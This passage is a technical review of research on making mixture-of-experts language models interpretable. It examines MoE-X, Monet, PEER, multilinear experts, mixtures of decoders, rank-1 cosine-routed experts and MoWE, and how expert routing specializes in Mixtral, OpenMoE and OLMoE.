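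It is less clear that sparsity is a good reason to choose an expert. Taken literally, the rule gives the highest score to an expert with no active neurons, which would contribute nothing. The language-modeling loss penalizes this, because a model that always ran such experts would predict badly. Liu and colleagues had also tried routing by the experts' own weights, but their router, Avg-K, does the opposite and runs the experts with the highest average input to their neurons, $\mu_h$. It reached a perplexity of 14.80 on the Pile, compared with 16.45 for Switch Transformer, a standard MoE design from Google. Their experts used GELU, so Avg-K and the sparsity rule have not been compared under equal conditions.

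Avg-K also performed well without load balancing, whereas MoE-X adds a standard balancing loss. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* warns that designs that simplify the experts, including MoE-X, remain sensitive to load imbalance.

### The chess comparison

Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with dense models and other MoE designs, matching the number of active parameters. Switch here means an ordinary MoE with eight GELU experts, two of which run at a time, as in MoE-X. For the MoE models, the scores use the scaled activations from the stacked layer.

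| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |

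MoE-X scored highest on both measures, with almost the same loss as the other models. But its lead over Switch in coverage was negligible, so an ordinary MoE already provided nearly all of the improvement in coverage over the dense model. This fits a later finding by Herbst and colleagues that, in much larger models, neurons in ordinary experts were less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers.

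Several designs meant to be interpretable did worse than the plain dense GELU model. These include GEGLU and SoLU, activation functions that other researchers had proposed partly for interpretability. Monet and PEER also scored below it on both measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that product keys are the cause for Monet and PEER, because they make the experts' router weights depend on one another. Monet's shared weights do not seem to be the main problem, since PEER gives its experts separate weights and still had a lower reconstruction score than either version of Monet.

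The result does not refute Park and colleagues' claims for Monet, because their evidence concerned which tokens activate an expert's gate, while the chess scores measure what neurons detect after the gates have scaled them. An expert could have a clear topic even if none of its neurons tracked one particular chess piece. Still, the chess test is the only direct numerical comparison of these designs, and it does not support the idea that very large pools of experts make neurons monosemantic.

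The comparison with SAEs is closer than the abstract of the MoE-X paper implies. MoE-X's coverage of 0.428 is below the 0.45 that Yang and colleagues measured for their own SAE, and its reconstruction score is about equal to the best score from Karvonen and colleagues. But in a separate experiment with models of different sizes, MoE-X outperformed an SAE with the same total number of parameters. It also beat dense models with equal active parameters at every size, mainly on reconstruction.

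### Which change produced the gain?

Yang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two changes:

| Experts | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | Sparsity-based | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | Sparsity-based | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement in reconstruction. Adding the new router to the ReLU version improved reconstruction by only 0.011, and adding it to the GELU version lowered coverage. With a single result for each configuration, differences this small could be noise. The gain is small for the most original part of the design, particularly as the router nearly halved the number of active neurons. Once most neurons are off, further sparsity seems to improve these scores very little.

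In the main comparison, ReLU lowered both scores for the dense models, although the preliminary study had found that sparsity usually helps. Perhaps sparsity helps only when a layer is wide enough. The dense layer had 4,096 neurons for all its features, while the MoE layer had four times as many.

The way the models were trained matters even more than the router. MoE-X did not start from random weights. Yang and colleagues first trained a dense model, copied its weights into the experts and then continued training, a method called upcycling. They did so because each expert sees only a quarter of the tokens when two of eight run, and because interpretability keeps improving with training even after the loss has leveled off. They compared the alternatives as follows:

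| Training | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained further | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, upcycled | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The fairest dense baseline for the upcycled model is the one that was trained further. Using it reduces MoE-X's lead in board reconstruction from 0.232 to 0.166. Without upcycling, MoE-X reconstructs the board slightly worse than that baseline, so the architecture alone is not enough to produce the main reported score.

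Upcycling may also have widened MoE-X's lead over Monet and PEER. Yang and colleagues describe upcycling only for MoE-X, and a dense layer's weights don't fit directly into Monet's shared halves. But MoE-X trained from scratch still scored clearly higher than both, so the starting weights don't explain the whole difference.

### Does a bigger layer win by having more neurons?

Coverage takes the best neuron for each property, and a larger layer has more candidates. The dense models in the main table have 4,096 neurons, while Switch and MoE-X have 16,384. Suppose one neuron in 10,000 matches a given property fairly well by chance. The smaller layer then has a 34 percent chance of containing such a neuron, and the larger one 81 percent. The larger layer would get higher coverage even if its neurons were no more meaningful on average.

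Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found this effect in SAEs for image models. They matched latents to human labels, such as the color of a bird's wing, and took the best F1 score for each label. Even untrained SAEs scored higher with more latents, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

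They also tested whether the matched latents responded to edits of a single image attribute, such as changing a bird's plain breast to a spotted one. For one common type of SAE trained on bird images, matching scores kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked with far fewer latents and then fell sharply. A higher matching score from a larger pool can therefore be a less reliable sign of what a unit detects.

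The problem affects some of the MoE-X results more than others. Switch and MoE-X have the same number of neurons, so the number of candidates cannot explain the gap between them in reconstruction. The most doubtful results are the rise in coverage from the dense model to Switch, from 0.356 to 0.424, and the preliminary finding that wider dense layers have higher coverage. Accidental matches probably do not account for most of the dense or Switch score, since SAEs on a random chess model reached only 0.11. But this does not show how much a pool four times as large adds, and Yang and colleagues do not report an untrained baseline. A simple check would be to compute coverage for random samples of 4,096 of MoE-X's neurons.

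A large pool of candidates does not guarantee a high score. Monet and PEER have far more experts but still had low coverage.

Coverage also depends on at most 768 of the 16,384 neurons, less than 5 percent, because it uses only the best neuron for each of the 768 properties. The rest could all be polysemantic without lowering the score. To understand the whole layer, an analyst also needs to know about typical neurons.

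### From chess to text

For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues trained small and medium models on web pages and compared them with GPT-2, an older dense model from OpenAI, at the same two sizes. Perplexities on four test sets were as follows:

| Model | OpenWebText | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 22.83 | 44.36 | 49.89 | 32.71 |
| GPT-2 small with SAE | 31.60 | 49.16 | 55.33 | 38.21 |
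| Switch small | 18.36 | 38.90 | 45.22 | 27.63 |
| MoE-X small | 19.42 | 42.58 | 43.80 | 28.11 |
| GPT-2 medium | 17.19 | 35.70 | 37.87 | 24.31 |
| Switch medium | 15.43 | 34.71 | 35.41 | 20.82 |
| MoE-X medium | 14.78 | 35.16 | 35.01 | 21.34 |

MoE-X outperformed GPT-2 in every comparison, but it had about 1.5 times as many active parameters (180 million against 124 million at the small size). Switch is a more informative baseline, and it had lower perplexity than MoE-X in five of the eight cases and higher in the other three, so making the experts sparse reduced performance little or not at all.

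To measure interpretability, Yang and colleagues picked 1,000 units at random. For each one, the language model Llama 3.1 70B read 20 passages that activated the unit and wrote a short description. It then used the description to judge which of 200 other passages would activate the unit. Half of them did, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. MoE-X small did about as well as an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, and MoE-X medium did better.

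Because the units were chosen at random, the result describes typical neurons and does not favor larger layers. This makes it better evidence for monosemantic neurons than the chess coverage score. However, the only model that beat the SAE was medium-sized, while the SAE came from a small model. An SAE trained on GPT-2 medium might have done better too. The evidence shows that, at equal size, MoE-X's neurons are about as easy to describe as SAE latents. That would still be useful, because getting them doesn't require training a second network.

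The published examples are mostly surface patterns. In expert 2 of the small model, one neuron responds to times of day, another to hyphenated compounds and a third to repeated punctuation marks. Expert 6 has neurons for the capitals at the start of acronyms, for parentheses around numbers or letters, and for contractions. Neither expert has an obvious theme, although each of these neurons has a clear meaning. But in the chess model, Yang and colleagues report that the input weights of neurons in four of the eight experts form clusters. The router may have caused this clustering directly, because it scores each expert by the average of its neurons' input weights.

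### What the wide layer writes

The identity makes the hidden layer wider but leaves the output as narrow as before. All 16,384 neurons still write to the same 512 numbers of the residual stream. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, tested whether those output numbers, which they call coordinates, have meanings of their own. A language model described each coordinate from passages in which it was strongly active, then rated how well the description fit new passages. If $r$ is that rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q$ is the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate, the score is

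$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

An ordinary MoE scored 0.268 and a dense model 0.375. Experts may therefore make a layer's neurons easier to interpret but its output coordinates harder to interpret. Mankash and colleagues attribute the MoE's low score to experts with different specialties adding their outputs to the same coordinates.

Their own design gives each expert one coordinate that no other expert in the layer can write to. It scored 0.523, slightly above the 0.489 of an SAE trained on the dense model's outputs. Its cross-entropy loss was 2.417, compared with 2.452 for the dense model and 2.22 for the ordinary MoE, which had about a third more parameters. Separating the outputs made them much easier to describe but lost most of the performance gain that experts normally provide.

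## Which other designs aim at readable experts?

Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE), the design that Mankash and colleagues tested, restricts where each expert can write its output but leaves the inside of the expert unchanged. Other designs change the experts themselves. Some, such as Monet, pack thousands of experts into shared weights, while others, such as PEER, shrink each expert to a single neuron. Much of this work includes interventions, in which researchers activate, remove or rewrite an expert to see whether the model changes as the expert's label would suggest.

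### Thousands of experts in one tensor

In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues reduce each expert to a single matrix $W_n$ with no neurons of its own. For an input $z$ and router weights $a_n$, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n z$$

The router uses entmax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero, so it needs no top-k rule. It also didn't need a load-balancing loss.

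With 512 experts and vectors of 768 numbers, the matrices would have about 302 million weights. Together they form a tensor, an array with three indices (expert, output entry and input entry). The multilinear layer never stores this array, because it can build every entry from three small tables:

$$W_n[o, i] = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{nr}\, q_{ro}\, p_{ri}$$

With $R = 512$, the tables have only about a million numbers in total. Substituting this formula into the first equation gives

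$$y = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \left( \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n c_{nr} \right) (p_r \cdot z)\, q_r$$

All the experts therefore share the same $R$ components. Component $r$ reads the direction $p_r$ and writes the direction $q_r$, and each expert is just a list of $R$ multipliers, one per component.

Suppose a token gives two components readings of 3 and 1. Expert A has multipliers $(2, 0)$, expert B has $(1, -1)$, and each has a router weight of 0.5. Expert A outputs $6q_1$ and expert B outputs $3q_1 - q_2$, so the layer's output is $4.5q_1 - 0.5q_2$. The layer gets the same result by first averaging the multipliers to $(1.5, -0.5)$ and then applying each component once. Because the experts share these components, adding more experts takes very little extra computation and few extra weights. A language model the size of GPT-2 small, with 256 experts per block, needs 57 million feed-forward weights in this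 form, compared with 14.5 billion for an ordinary MoE with as many experts.

Experts in this design share more than those in Monet, where two experts have at most one half in common. No expert can read or write a direction that the shared components lack. With a fixed number of parameters, adding experts means using fewer components. A layer with 512 experts had only 165 components when it was sized to match one linear layer. A second factorization, the tensor ring, eases this trade-off by using fewer numbers per expert.

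### Does removing an expert harm only one class?

Oldfield and colleagues tested specialization by fine-tuning two image models, CLIP and DINO, to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each model had a multilinear layer at or just before the output. In a CLIP model with 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256 experts, many experts handled a single class or a broader category.

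They then removed one expert at a time. Let $d_c$ be the fraction of its accuracy on class $c$ that the model loses. The expert's polysemanticity is the distance between the list of all 1,000 losses, $d$, and a list $e$ with a 1 for the most affected class and 0 everywhere else:

$$p = \lVert d - e \rVert$$

| Effect of removing the expert | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|
| One class loses all its accuracy | 0 |
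| One class loses half | 0.5 |
| One class loses 5 percent | 0.95 |
| Two classes lose everything | 1 |
| Three classes lose everything | 1.41 |

The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, for both image models. This is causal evidence, which lists of top images cannot provide. But as the table shows, the score combines how focused an expert is with how much the model depends on it. An expert with a faint effect on one class scores almost as badly as an expert that two classes depend on completely. Some of the fall is also expected, because 32 experts dividing the work evenly must cover about 31 classes each, while 1,024 experts could have one each. The averages also leave out experts whose removal changed nothing.

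Oldfield and colleagues used router weights to correct a bias in a model that labeled photographs of faces. The model, which had 128 experts in its last layer, recognized only 41 percent of blond men as blond. The researchers averaged the router weights over training images of blond men, then raised the "blond" score of each new image in proportion to how well its weights matched that average. Accuracy on blond men rose to 85 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9 to 94.9 percent. Raising the score equally for every image helped blond men almost as much but lowered overall accuracy to 92.4 percent. The pattern of weights across the experts therefore helps identify which images need correcting, even if no single expert represents blond men.

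The evidence for language consists of examples. Their version of GPT-2, which had a slightly higher loss than the dense model (2.893 against 2.876), had one expert for compound adjectives and another for equality and comparison operators. In a larger model, with 2,048 experts per layer, they steered the text by adding an expert's router direction to every token's vector before the layer. The model then completed "The biggest issue of today's world is" with text about the weather, policing, programming or foreign politics, depending on the expert. They chose these four experts by hand and report that many others did not steer the text in an interpretable way. Adding the direction also changes the input to every expert in the layer, so the effect may not come from the chosen expert alone.

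### A mixture of decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, applied factorized experts to finished language models. They train a new layer, called a mixture of decoders, to imitate an existing feed-forward layer. It computes a full set of ordinary neurons $h$, and each expert then rescales the coordinates of the output:

$$y = \left( \sum_n a_n c_n \right) \odot (Vh)$$

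An expert is again a list of multipliers, $c_n$, but with one for each output coordinate. If no multiplier is zero, the expert's matrix has the same rank as $V$, so its outputs can span as many dimensions as those of the original output matrix. The usual alternative is a transcoder, a very wide layer with few active neurons that is also trained to imitate the original layer. With 32 active neurons, a transcoder's output must be a combination of 32 fixed directions, which makes accurate imitation harder.

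In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, inserting a mixture of decoders raised the loss less than inserting a transcoder of the same size, however few units were active. The replacement for one layer of Llama 3.2 3B had 86,015 experts. Single experts were about as interpretable as single transcoder neurons, judging by how well they predicted the topics of news articles and how well steering with them worked.

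However, the design that makes a mixture of decoders more accurate also makes its experts harder to interpret. A transcoder neuron always writes in the same direction, while an expert in a mixture of decoders rescales $Vh$, which depends on thousands of dense neurons and differs from token to token. A label for when the expert is active therefore leaves much of its contribution unexplained. The layers also tended to develop one shared expert that applies a common transformation to all tokens, though they could be trained without one with slightly lower accuracy.

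### Reading an expert through the vocabulary

An expert with only one neuron avoids this problem, because its output has a fixed direction. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) use such experts, which they call rank-1 experts, in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Each has the same form as an expert in PEER, $\sigma(u_i \cdot x)\,v_i$. Their models, trained on Wikipedia articles, have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts.

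The router compresses the token's vector to 64 numbers with a matrix $P$ and compares its direction with a learned point for each expert, called a centroid:

$$s_i = \cos(Px, c_i) = \frac{Px \cdot c_i}{\lVert Px \rVert\, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

Because the score is a cosine, an expert cannot win more tokens just by having a longer centroid.

To interpret an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak use the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If $m_t$ is the matrix's row for token $t$, then adding $v_i$ to the residual stream changes that token's score by $m_t \cdot v_i$, ignoring later layers and normalization. Sorting the vocabulary by this number shows which tokens the expert promotes most:

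| Layer | Expert | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | the, comma, period, of, and |
| 3 | 71 | six, three, four, five, eight |
| 5 | 733 | London, Paris, Berlin, Rome |
| 6 | 88 | -ing, -ed, -ly, -tion, -ment |
| 6 | 224 | trouble, pain, disease, surgery |
| 7 | 760 | before, after, prior, earlier |

Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten tokens of each of the 8,192 experts and judged only 15 percent to be clear specialists, although they call these experts "monosemantic by construction". Another 8 percent respond to one kind of token and promote another, such as responding to verb stems and promoting suffixes. About 12 percent respond to very common tokens and formatting fragments, and the remaining 65 percent are moderately polysemantic.

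These figures contradict the phrase unless it refers only to the form of the output. As with PEER's experts, a fixed output direction can still promote several unrelated words. The count of about 1,200 clear specialists is still useful, though it depends on the researchers' judgment of short word lists. An automatic method that grouped experts by the words they promote left 73.5 percent of the experts ungrouped.

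### Steering and rewriting one-neuron experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak also tested whether the labels predict what the experts do. To steer the model, they moved a token's position in the router's space toward the centroid of a chosen expert:

$$\text{new position} = \frac{P x / \lVert P x \rVert + \lambda c_i}{\big\lVert P x / \lVert P x \rVert + \lambda c_i \big\rVert}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". The median increase for geographic words was 56 percent. Effects in other categories ranged from 84 percent for small numbers to 3 percent for social words such as "family".

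This kind of steering tests a region of the router's space more than a single expert, because the new position also changes which other experts run. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's test of steering toward two experts at once, steering toward time alone raised time words by 567 percent. Adding a geographic expert in the same layer cut the increase to 41 percent, while adding a number expert in a different layer instead cut it only to 513 percent.

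Blocking an expert is a more specific test. Blocking an expert on time lowered the probability of time words by 34 percent on relevant prompts, and blocking an expert on geography lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 percent. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts run on a token, so a random expert would usually have been idle. A better comparison would block other experts that were running with similar weights.

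The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the geographic expert's output vector. The probability of geographic words fell by 46 percent on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts. This supports the label for that expert, but the result does not extend to the majority of experts, which have no clear labels.

Experts can also be steered in a model with an ordinary linear router. Adding a constant to the score of a geographic expert in such a model raised the probability of geographic words by up to 293 percent. In the same comparison, steering a cosine model toward time words raised their probability by up to 107 percent. These figures can't rank the two routers because the word categories differ, but they show that linear routers allow steering of a similar size. The linear model also had a slightly lower perplexity, 32.8 compared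 with 33.9 and 34.6 for the two cosine models.

Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that cosine routing is still more transparent, because an analyst can find experts by inspecting their centroids instead of running the model on test prompts. However, for six of their ten categories, they found experts from the output vectors, which a model with linear routing also has.

Only one of the router's four first-choice experts for the word "bank" was the same in a sentence about a river and in one about a central bank. Across 15 pairs of equally common words, the router separated grammatical words from content words in every layer, so its choices did not depend on word frequency alone.

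*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) addresses the transparency of routing rather than of the experts themselves. It describes models whose routers share a record of 128 numbers, which every MoE layer updates. An analyst can split the record's influence on any later routing choice exactly into contributions from earlier layers. Removing that influence changed which two experts ran in 88 percent of decisions in one family of models and 70 percent in another. The record accounts for only part of a routing decision, and Javat and Kazakov do not require the experts to have meanings or test whether they do.

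### One output coordinate per expert

MoWE constrains the output further. A rank-1 expert can write in any direction, so the outputs of two experts usually overlap. In MoWE, expert $e$ reads the whole residual stream but returns a single number, $u_e(x)$, which the layer puts in coordinate $e$ of its update:

$$y_e = \begin{cases} g_e\, u_e(x) & \text{if the router selects expert } e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

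In the language models of Mankash and colleagues, the residual stream has 768 coordinates, so each layer has 768 experts. The router selects 38 of them per token. Each expert is a small network with eight neurons:

$$u_e(x) = w_e \cdot \big[ (A_e x) \odot \text{SiLU}(B_e x) \big]$$

where SiLU is another name for the Swish function.

If experts 2 and 4 in a four-expert layer run with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and return 5 and −2, the update is $(0, 3, 0, -0.8)$, and an analyst can tell which expert produced each number. In an ordinary MoE, both experts would add to all four coordinates, and the analyst could not tell their contributions apart from the sum alone.

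If the experts are stacked into one wide layer, as Yang and colleagues did for MoE-X, the layer has 6,144 neurons, but each output coordinate depends on only eight of them. Without this restriction, any neuron could contribute to any coordinate, and the layer would be an ordinary MoE.

### A task with 32 hidden causes

Mankash and colleagues first tested the design on an artificial task with a known answer. Each example has one of 32 hidden causes. The cause determines which of 256 input bits and, separately, which of 128 target bits are likely to be on. The model must predict the target bits from the input bits, so it has to infer the cause, which it never receives as a label.

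Dense, ordinary MoE and MoWE models all predicted 97.8 percent of target bits correctly and the whole target 6.0 percent of the time. The second figure is about as high as the task allows. A cause turns on each of its eight target bits with probability 0.95 and each of the other 120 with probability 0.02, so even a prediction based on the true cause would match the whole target only $0.95^8 \times 0.98^{120} \approx 5.9$ percent of the time. The models learned the task equally well, so differences in how they represent the causes can't be due to differences in performance.

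Both kinds of MoE routed by cause. The selected experts carried about 3.0 nats of information about it, out of a maximum of $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$. To see whether the outputs kept the causes apart, Mankash and colleagues measured how strongly each coordinate correlated with each cause and converted the strengths to shares $p_c$ that add up to one. They then computed

$$\text{purity} = \max_c p_c, \qquad \text{effective causes} = \exp\left(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\right)$$

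A coordinate that responds equally to four causes has a purity of 0.25 and four effective causes. MoWE's coordinates had higher purity and fewer effective causes than those of the other models.

The same was true for groups of four neighboring coordinates. It was also true when the researchers set one group to zero and measured which causes became harder to predict. These two tests favor MoWE somewhat, because each of its 32 experts in this task is assigned one such group, while the groups are arbitrary in the other models. The test on single coordinates is fairer, and its result shows that routing by cause is not enough to make the output coordinates separate the causes.

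### What the coordinate scores compare

The language models had 19 layers and trained on 10 billion tokens, half from scientific text and half from source code. Mankash and colleagues matched the computation per token almost exactly between the dense model and MoWE, while the ordinary MoE used about 3 percent more. The last column repeats the specificity test after a random rotation:

| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
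|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |
| Ordinary MoE | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

MoWE achieved only about 15 percent of the ordinary MoE's improvement in loss over the dense model. It trailed the dense model until about 5.5 billion tokens. In a shorter test with a wider residual stream of 1,024 coordinates, it was far behind after 3 billion tokens, with a loss of 3.35 compared with 3.03.

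The rotation replaces the 768 coordinates with 768 new ones, each a random mixture of all the old ones. It preserves all the information and the distances between vectors, changing only the axes. If the original coordinates are easier to describe than the rotated ones, the model's original axes have some meaning. MoWE's specificity fell sharply after rotation. The dense model's did not change, and the ordinary MoE's changed by a small amount that could be due to chance, so the coordinates of these two models are no more readable than arbitrary directions.

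Descriptions of the ordinary MoE's coordinates fit new passages slightly better than descriptions of MoWE's did, with average ratings of 0.63 and 0.60. But they fit other coordinates' passages almost as well, with an average rating of 0.50, compared with 0.16 for MoWE's, and specificity corrects for this. More than half of the top passages for the ordinary MoE's coordinates were code, so a vague description such as "source code" would suit many of them. Training on data that was half code may therefore have made the gap in specificity larger than it would be on more varied text.

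The comparison covers only output coordinates. In an ordinary MoE, each coordinate sums contributions from 38 active experts, and there is no reason to expect that sum to have one meaning even if every expert does. The layer's coordinates can therefore score low even if its neurons or experts are monosemantic. In MoWE, a coordinate is the entire output of one expert, so its score also describes the expert. A closer comparison would describe each expert in the ordinary MoE using the passages where its own weighted output is largest.

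MoWE's lead may also come from sparsity. Each of MoWE's coordinates is exactly zero on about 95 percent of tokens, while coordinates in the other two models are almost always nonzero. A rotation removes this sparsity along with the original axes, so the results don't show how much of the lead comes from separate writing and how much from sparsity.

### Against sparse autoencoders

For comparison, Mankash and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer's feed-forward update, with 12,288 latents and 38 active at a time. The SAE latents scored 0.556 on MoWE and 0.489 on the dense model. MoWE's own coordinates did about as well as the dense model's SAE latents. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.002 to 0.070, so the difference could be due to chance.

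This is a good result for coordinates that come directly from the model, but better SAEs might have scored higher. Each SAE trained on about 12 million examples, while Oldfield and colleagues used 480 million tokens for each replacement layer. On average, 52 percent of the dense model's latents and 70 percent of MoWE's were dead (never became active), and the scores include only live ones. An SAE also has up to 16 times as many units as there are coordinates, so it can represent finer distinctions with similar specificity.

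### Steering with a few coordinates

After labeling nearly all 14,592 coordinates in MoWE's 19 layers, Mankash and colleagues used the labels to trace a prediction. Given "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees" with probability 0.715. They set four active coordinates in different layers, with labels such as "measurement numbers", to zero. The score for "degrees" fell by 1.79, while zeroing random groups from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15 in 95 percent of cases.

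However, the probability of "degrees" fell only to 0.670. It would have fallen to about 0.30 if no other score had changed, so removing the four coordinates must have lowered the scores of competing words as well. The coordinates clearly matter on this prompt, but their effect is less specific to "degrees" than the fall in its score suggests.

The researchers then copied seven strongly active values from this prompt into "A rectangle has four" at 1.5 times their original strength. This made "degrees" the most likely next word, though its probability was only 0.098. None of 500 random sets of coordinates did the same. Mankash and colleagues chose the prompts, coordinates and strength while developing the example, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

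In a second case, the researchers tried to make the model refuse requests for instructions on building explosives. A detector that read 15 coordinates flagged 99 of 100 such requests and 8 of 100 harmless ones. When it flagged a request, the researchers added seven stored values from an earlier refusal at the point where the answer began "I am". The next word became "not" for all 99 flagged requests about explosives. When applied to the dense model, the same method detected 86 requests but produced no new refusals.

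"Not" is only the first word of a possible refusal, and the researchers did not test what the model wrote next. Six of the seven coordinates had labels about grammar, such as contractions and negation, so the intervention may have made the model more likely to write "I am not" without the coordinates representing refusal at all. A simple explanation for the failure in the dense model is that a dense update spreads over all 768 coordinates, so seven values capture little of it. A longer list of coordinates might have worked.

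### Separate only within a layer

MoWE's guarantee that experts do not overwrite one another applies only within a single layer. Expert 402 in layer 3 and expert 402 in layer 4 have different weights and can have unrelated meanings, but both write to coordinate 402 of the residual stream. Attention layers can also write to every coordinate. By the end of the model, each coordinate sums contributions from many sources, so an analyst has to read the updates layer by layer.

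MoWE's advantage over the dense model was also smaller outside the feed-forward layer. When Mankash and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream after each complete block, the latents scored 0.523 for MoWE and 0.506 for the dense model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

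## Does routing in ordinary mixture-of-experts models follow meaning?

Ordinary MoE models lack the constraints that designs such as Monet and MoWE build into their experts. The simplest way to check whether their routing follows meaning is to record which tokens each expert receives. Studies that did this between 2022 and 2024 got different results. Routing seemed to follow word classes in one model, individual tokens in another and subjects in a third.

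### Findings from 2022 to 2024

In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) passed a batch of text through a model with 32 experts per layer and looked at which tokens each expert received. In the encoder, which reads a passage with gaps for a decoder to fill, some experts received mostly punctuation, and others mostly verbs, proper names or articles. They selected these examples, and many other experts showed no clear pattern.

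They found no meaningful specialization in the decoder. To quantify this, they measured how widely each layer spread the placeholder tokens that mark the gaps among its experts. The routing entropy was 1.2 to 2.2 in the encoder, equivalent to even use of about three to nine experts, and 3.4 in the decoder, equivalent to even use of about 30 of the 32. A multilingual version of the model had no experts for single languages, and the English "for" and the French "pour" could go to the same expert.

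In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialized in particular subjects. They counted how many tokens from each part of the Pile went to each of Mixtral's eight experts in the first, middle and last layers. The shares were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and the difference was slight. But indentation in code always went to the same experts, so they concluded that routing followed syntax to some extent. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Neighboring tokens are usually different words in the same context, so context probably affects routing there.

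Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, studied a model with 32 experts per layer. They too found little specialization by subject, or even by programming language, though Chinese text went more often to two experts and Japanese and Korean text to another. But their conclusion differed, because the clearest pattern they found was by token. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". These patterns hardly changed during training, even when the researchers changed the training data and objective.

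The strongest evidence for specialization came from OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64 experts per layer. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, measured

$$\text{domain specialization}(E, D) = \frac{\text{tokens from source } D \text{ on which expert } E \text{ runs}}{\text{all tokens from source } D}$$

Under uniform routing, each expert would run on 12.5 percent of tokens. One expert in the first layer ran on nearly all arXiv tokens, and many others ran on far more or far less than that share of tokens from particular sources. Routing was much more even for general web text.

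They also measured how consistently each token went to one expert. In layer 7, one expert was the first choice for "Jesus" in 98 percent of its occurrences and for "Holy" in 80 percent. Another was the first choice for "brother" in 91 percent and for "daughter" in 78 percent. In later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read.

### Why the results differ

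Muennighoff and colleagues also applied their domain measure to Mixtral and found rates close to uniform, so the models differ. They suspect upcycling is the cause, as do Xue and colleagues. Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of a dense model, Mistral 7B, while OpenMoE's and OLMoE's experts started with separate random weights. When experts start as identical copies, the router's choice among them initially makes no difference to the output. MoE-X is also upcycled, and upcycling made its neurons better at tracking chess pieces, so weakly specialized routing does not imply polysemantic neurons.

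The number of experts also affects how much each one can specialize by subject. In Mixtral, a subject can be at most four times as common among an average expert's tokens as in the text overall, while in OLMoE it can be at most eight times as common.

Some of the disagreement is about emphasis. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each part, they computed the ratio on the left:

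$$\frac{P(\text{source} \mid \text{expert})}{P(\text{source})} = \frac{P(\text{expert} \mid \text{source})}{P(\text{expert})}$$

The right-hand side, which equals the left-hand side by Bayes' rule, is the OLMoE measure divided by how often the expert runs overall. An expert that runs on 12.5 percent of all tokens and 50 percent of arXiv tokens scores 50 percent on the OLMoE measure and has a ratio of 4. In gpt-oss-20b, most ratios were close to 1, though some experts had much higher ratios for GitHub or arXiv. A model can therefore have striking examples of specialized experts even if most of its experts show little preference between sources.

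Experts can also seem to specialize by subject because of vocabulary alone. If equals signs are common in code and rare in news, an expert that receives every equals sign will seem to specialize in code, even if routing doesn't depend on the subject of the text. Xue and colleagues found an expert that received many tokens from code and mathematics because the router tended to send it "=" and line breaks. Muennighoff and colleagues also describe domain and vocabulary specialization as closely linked.

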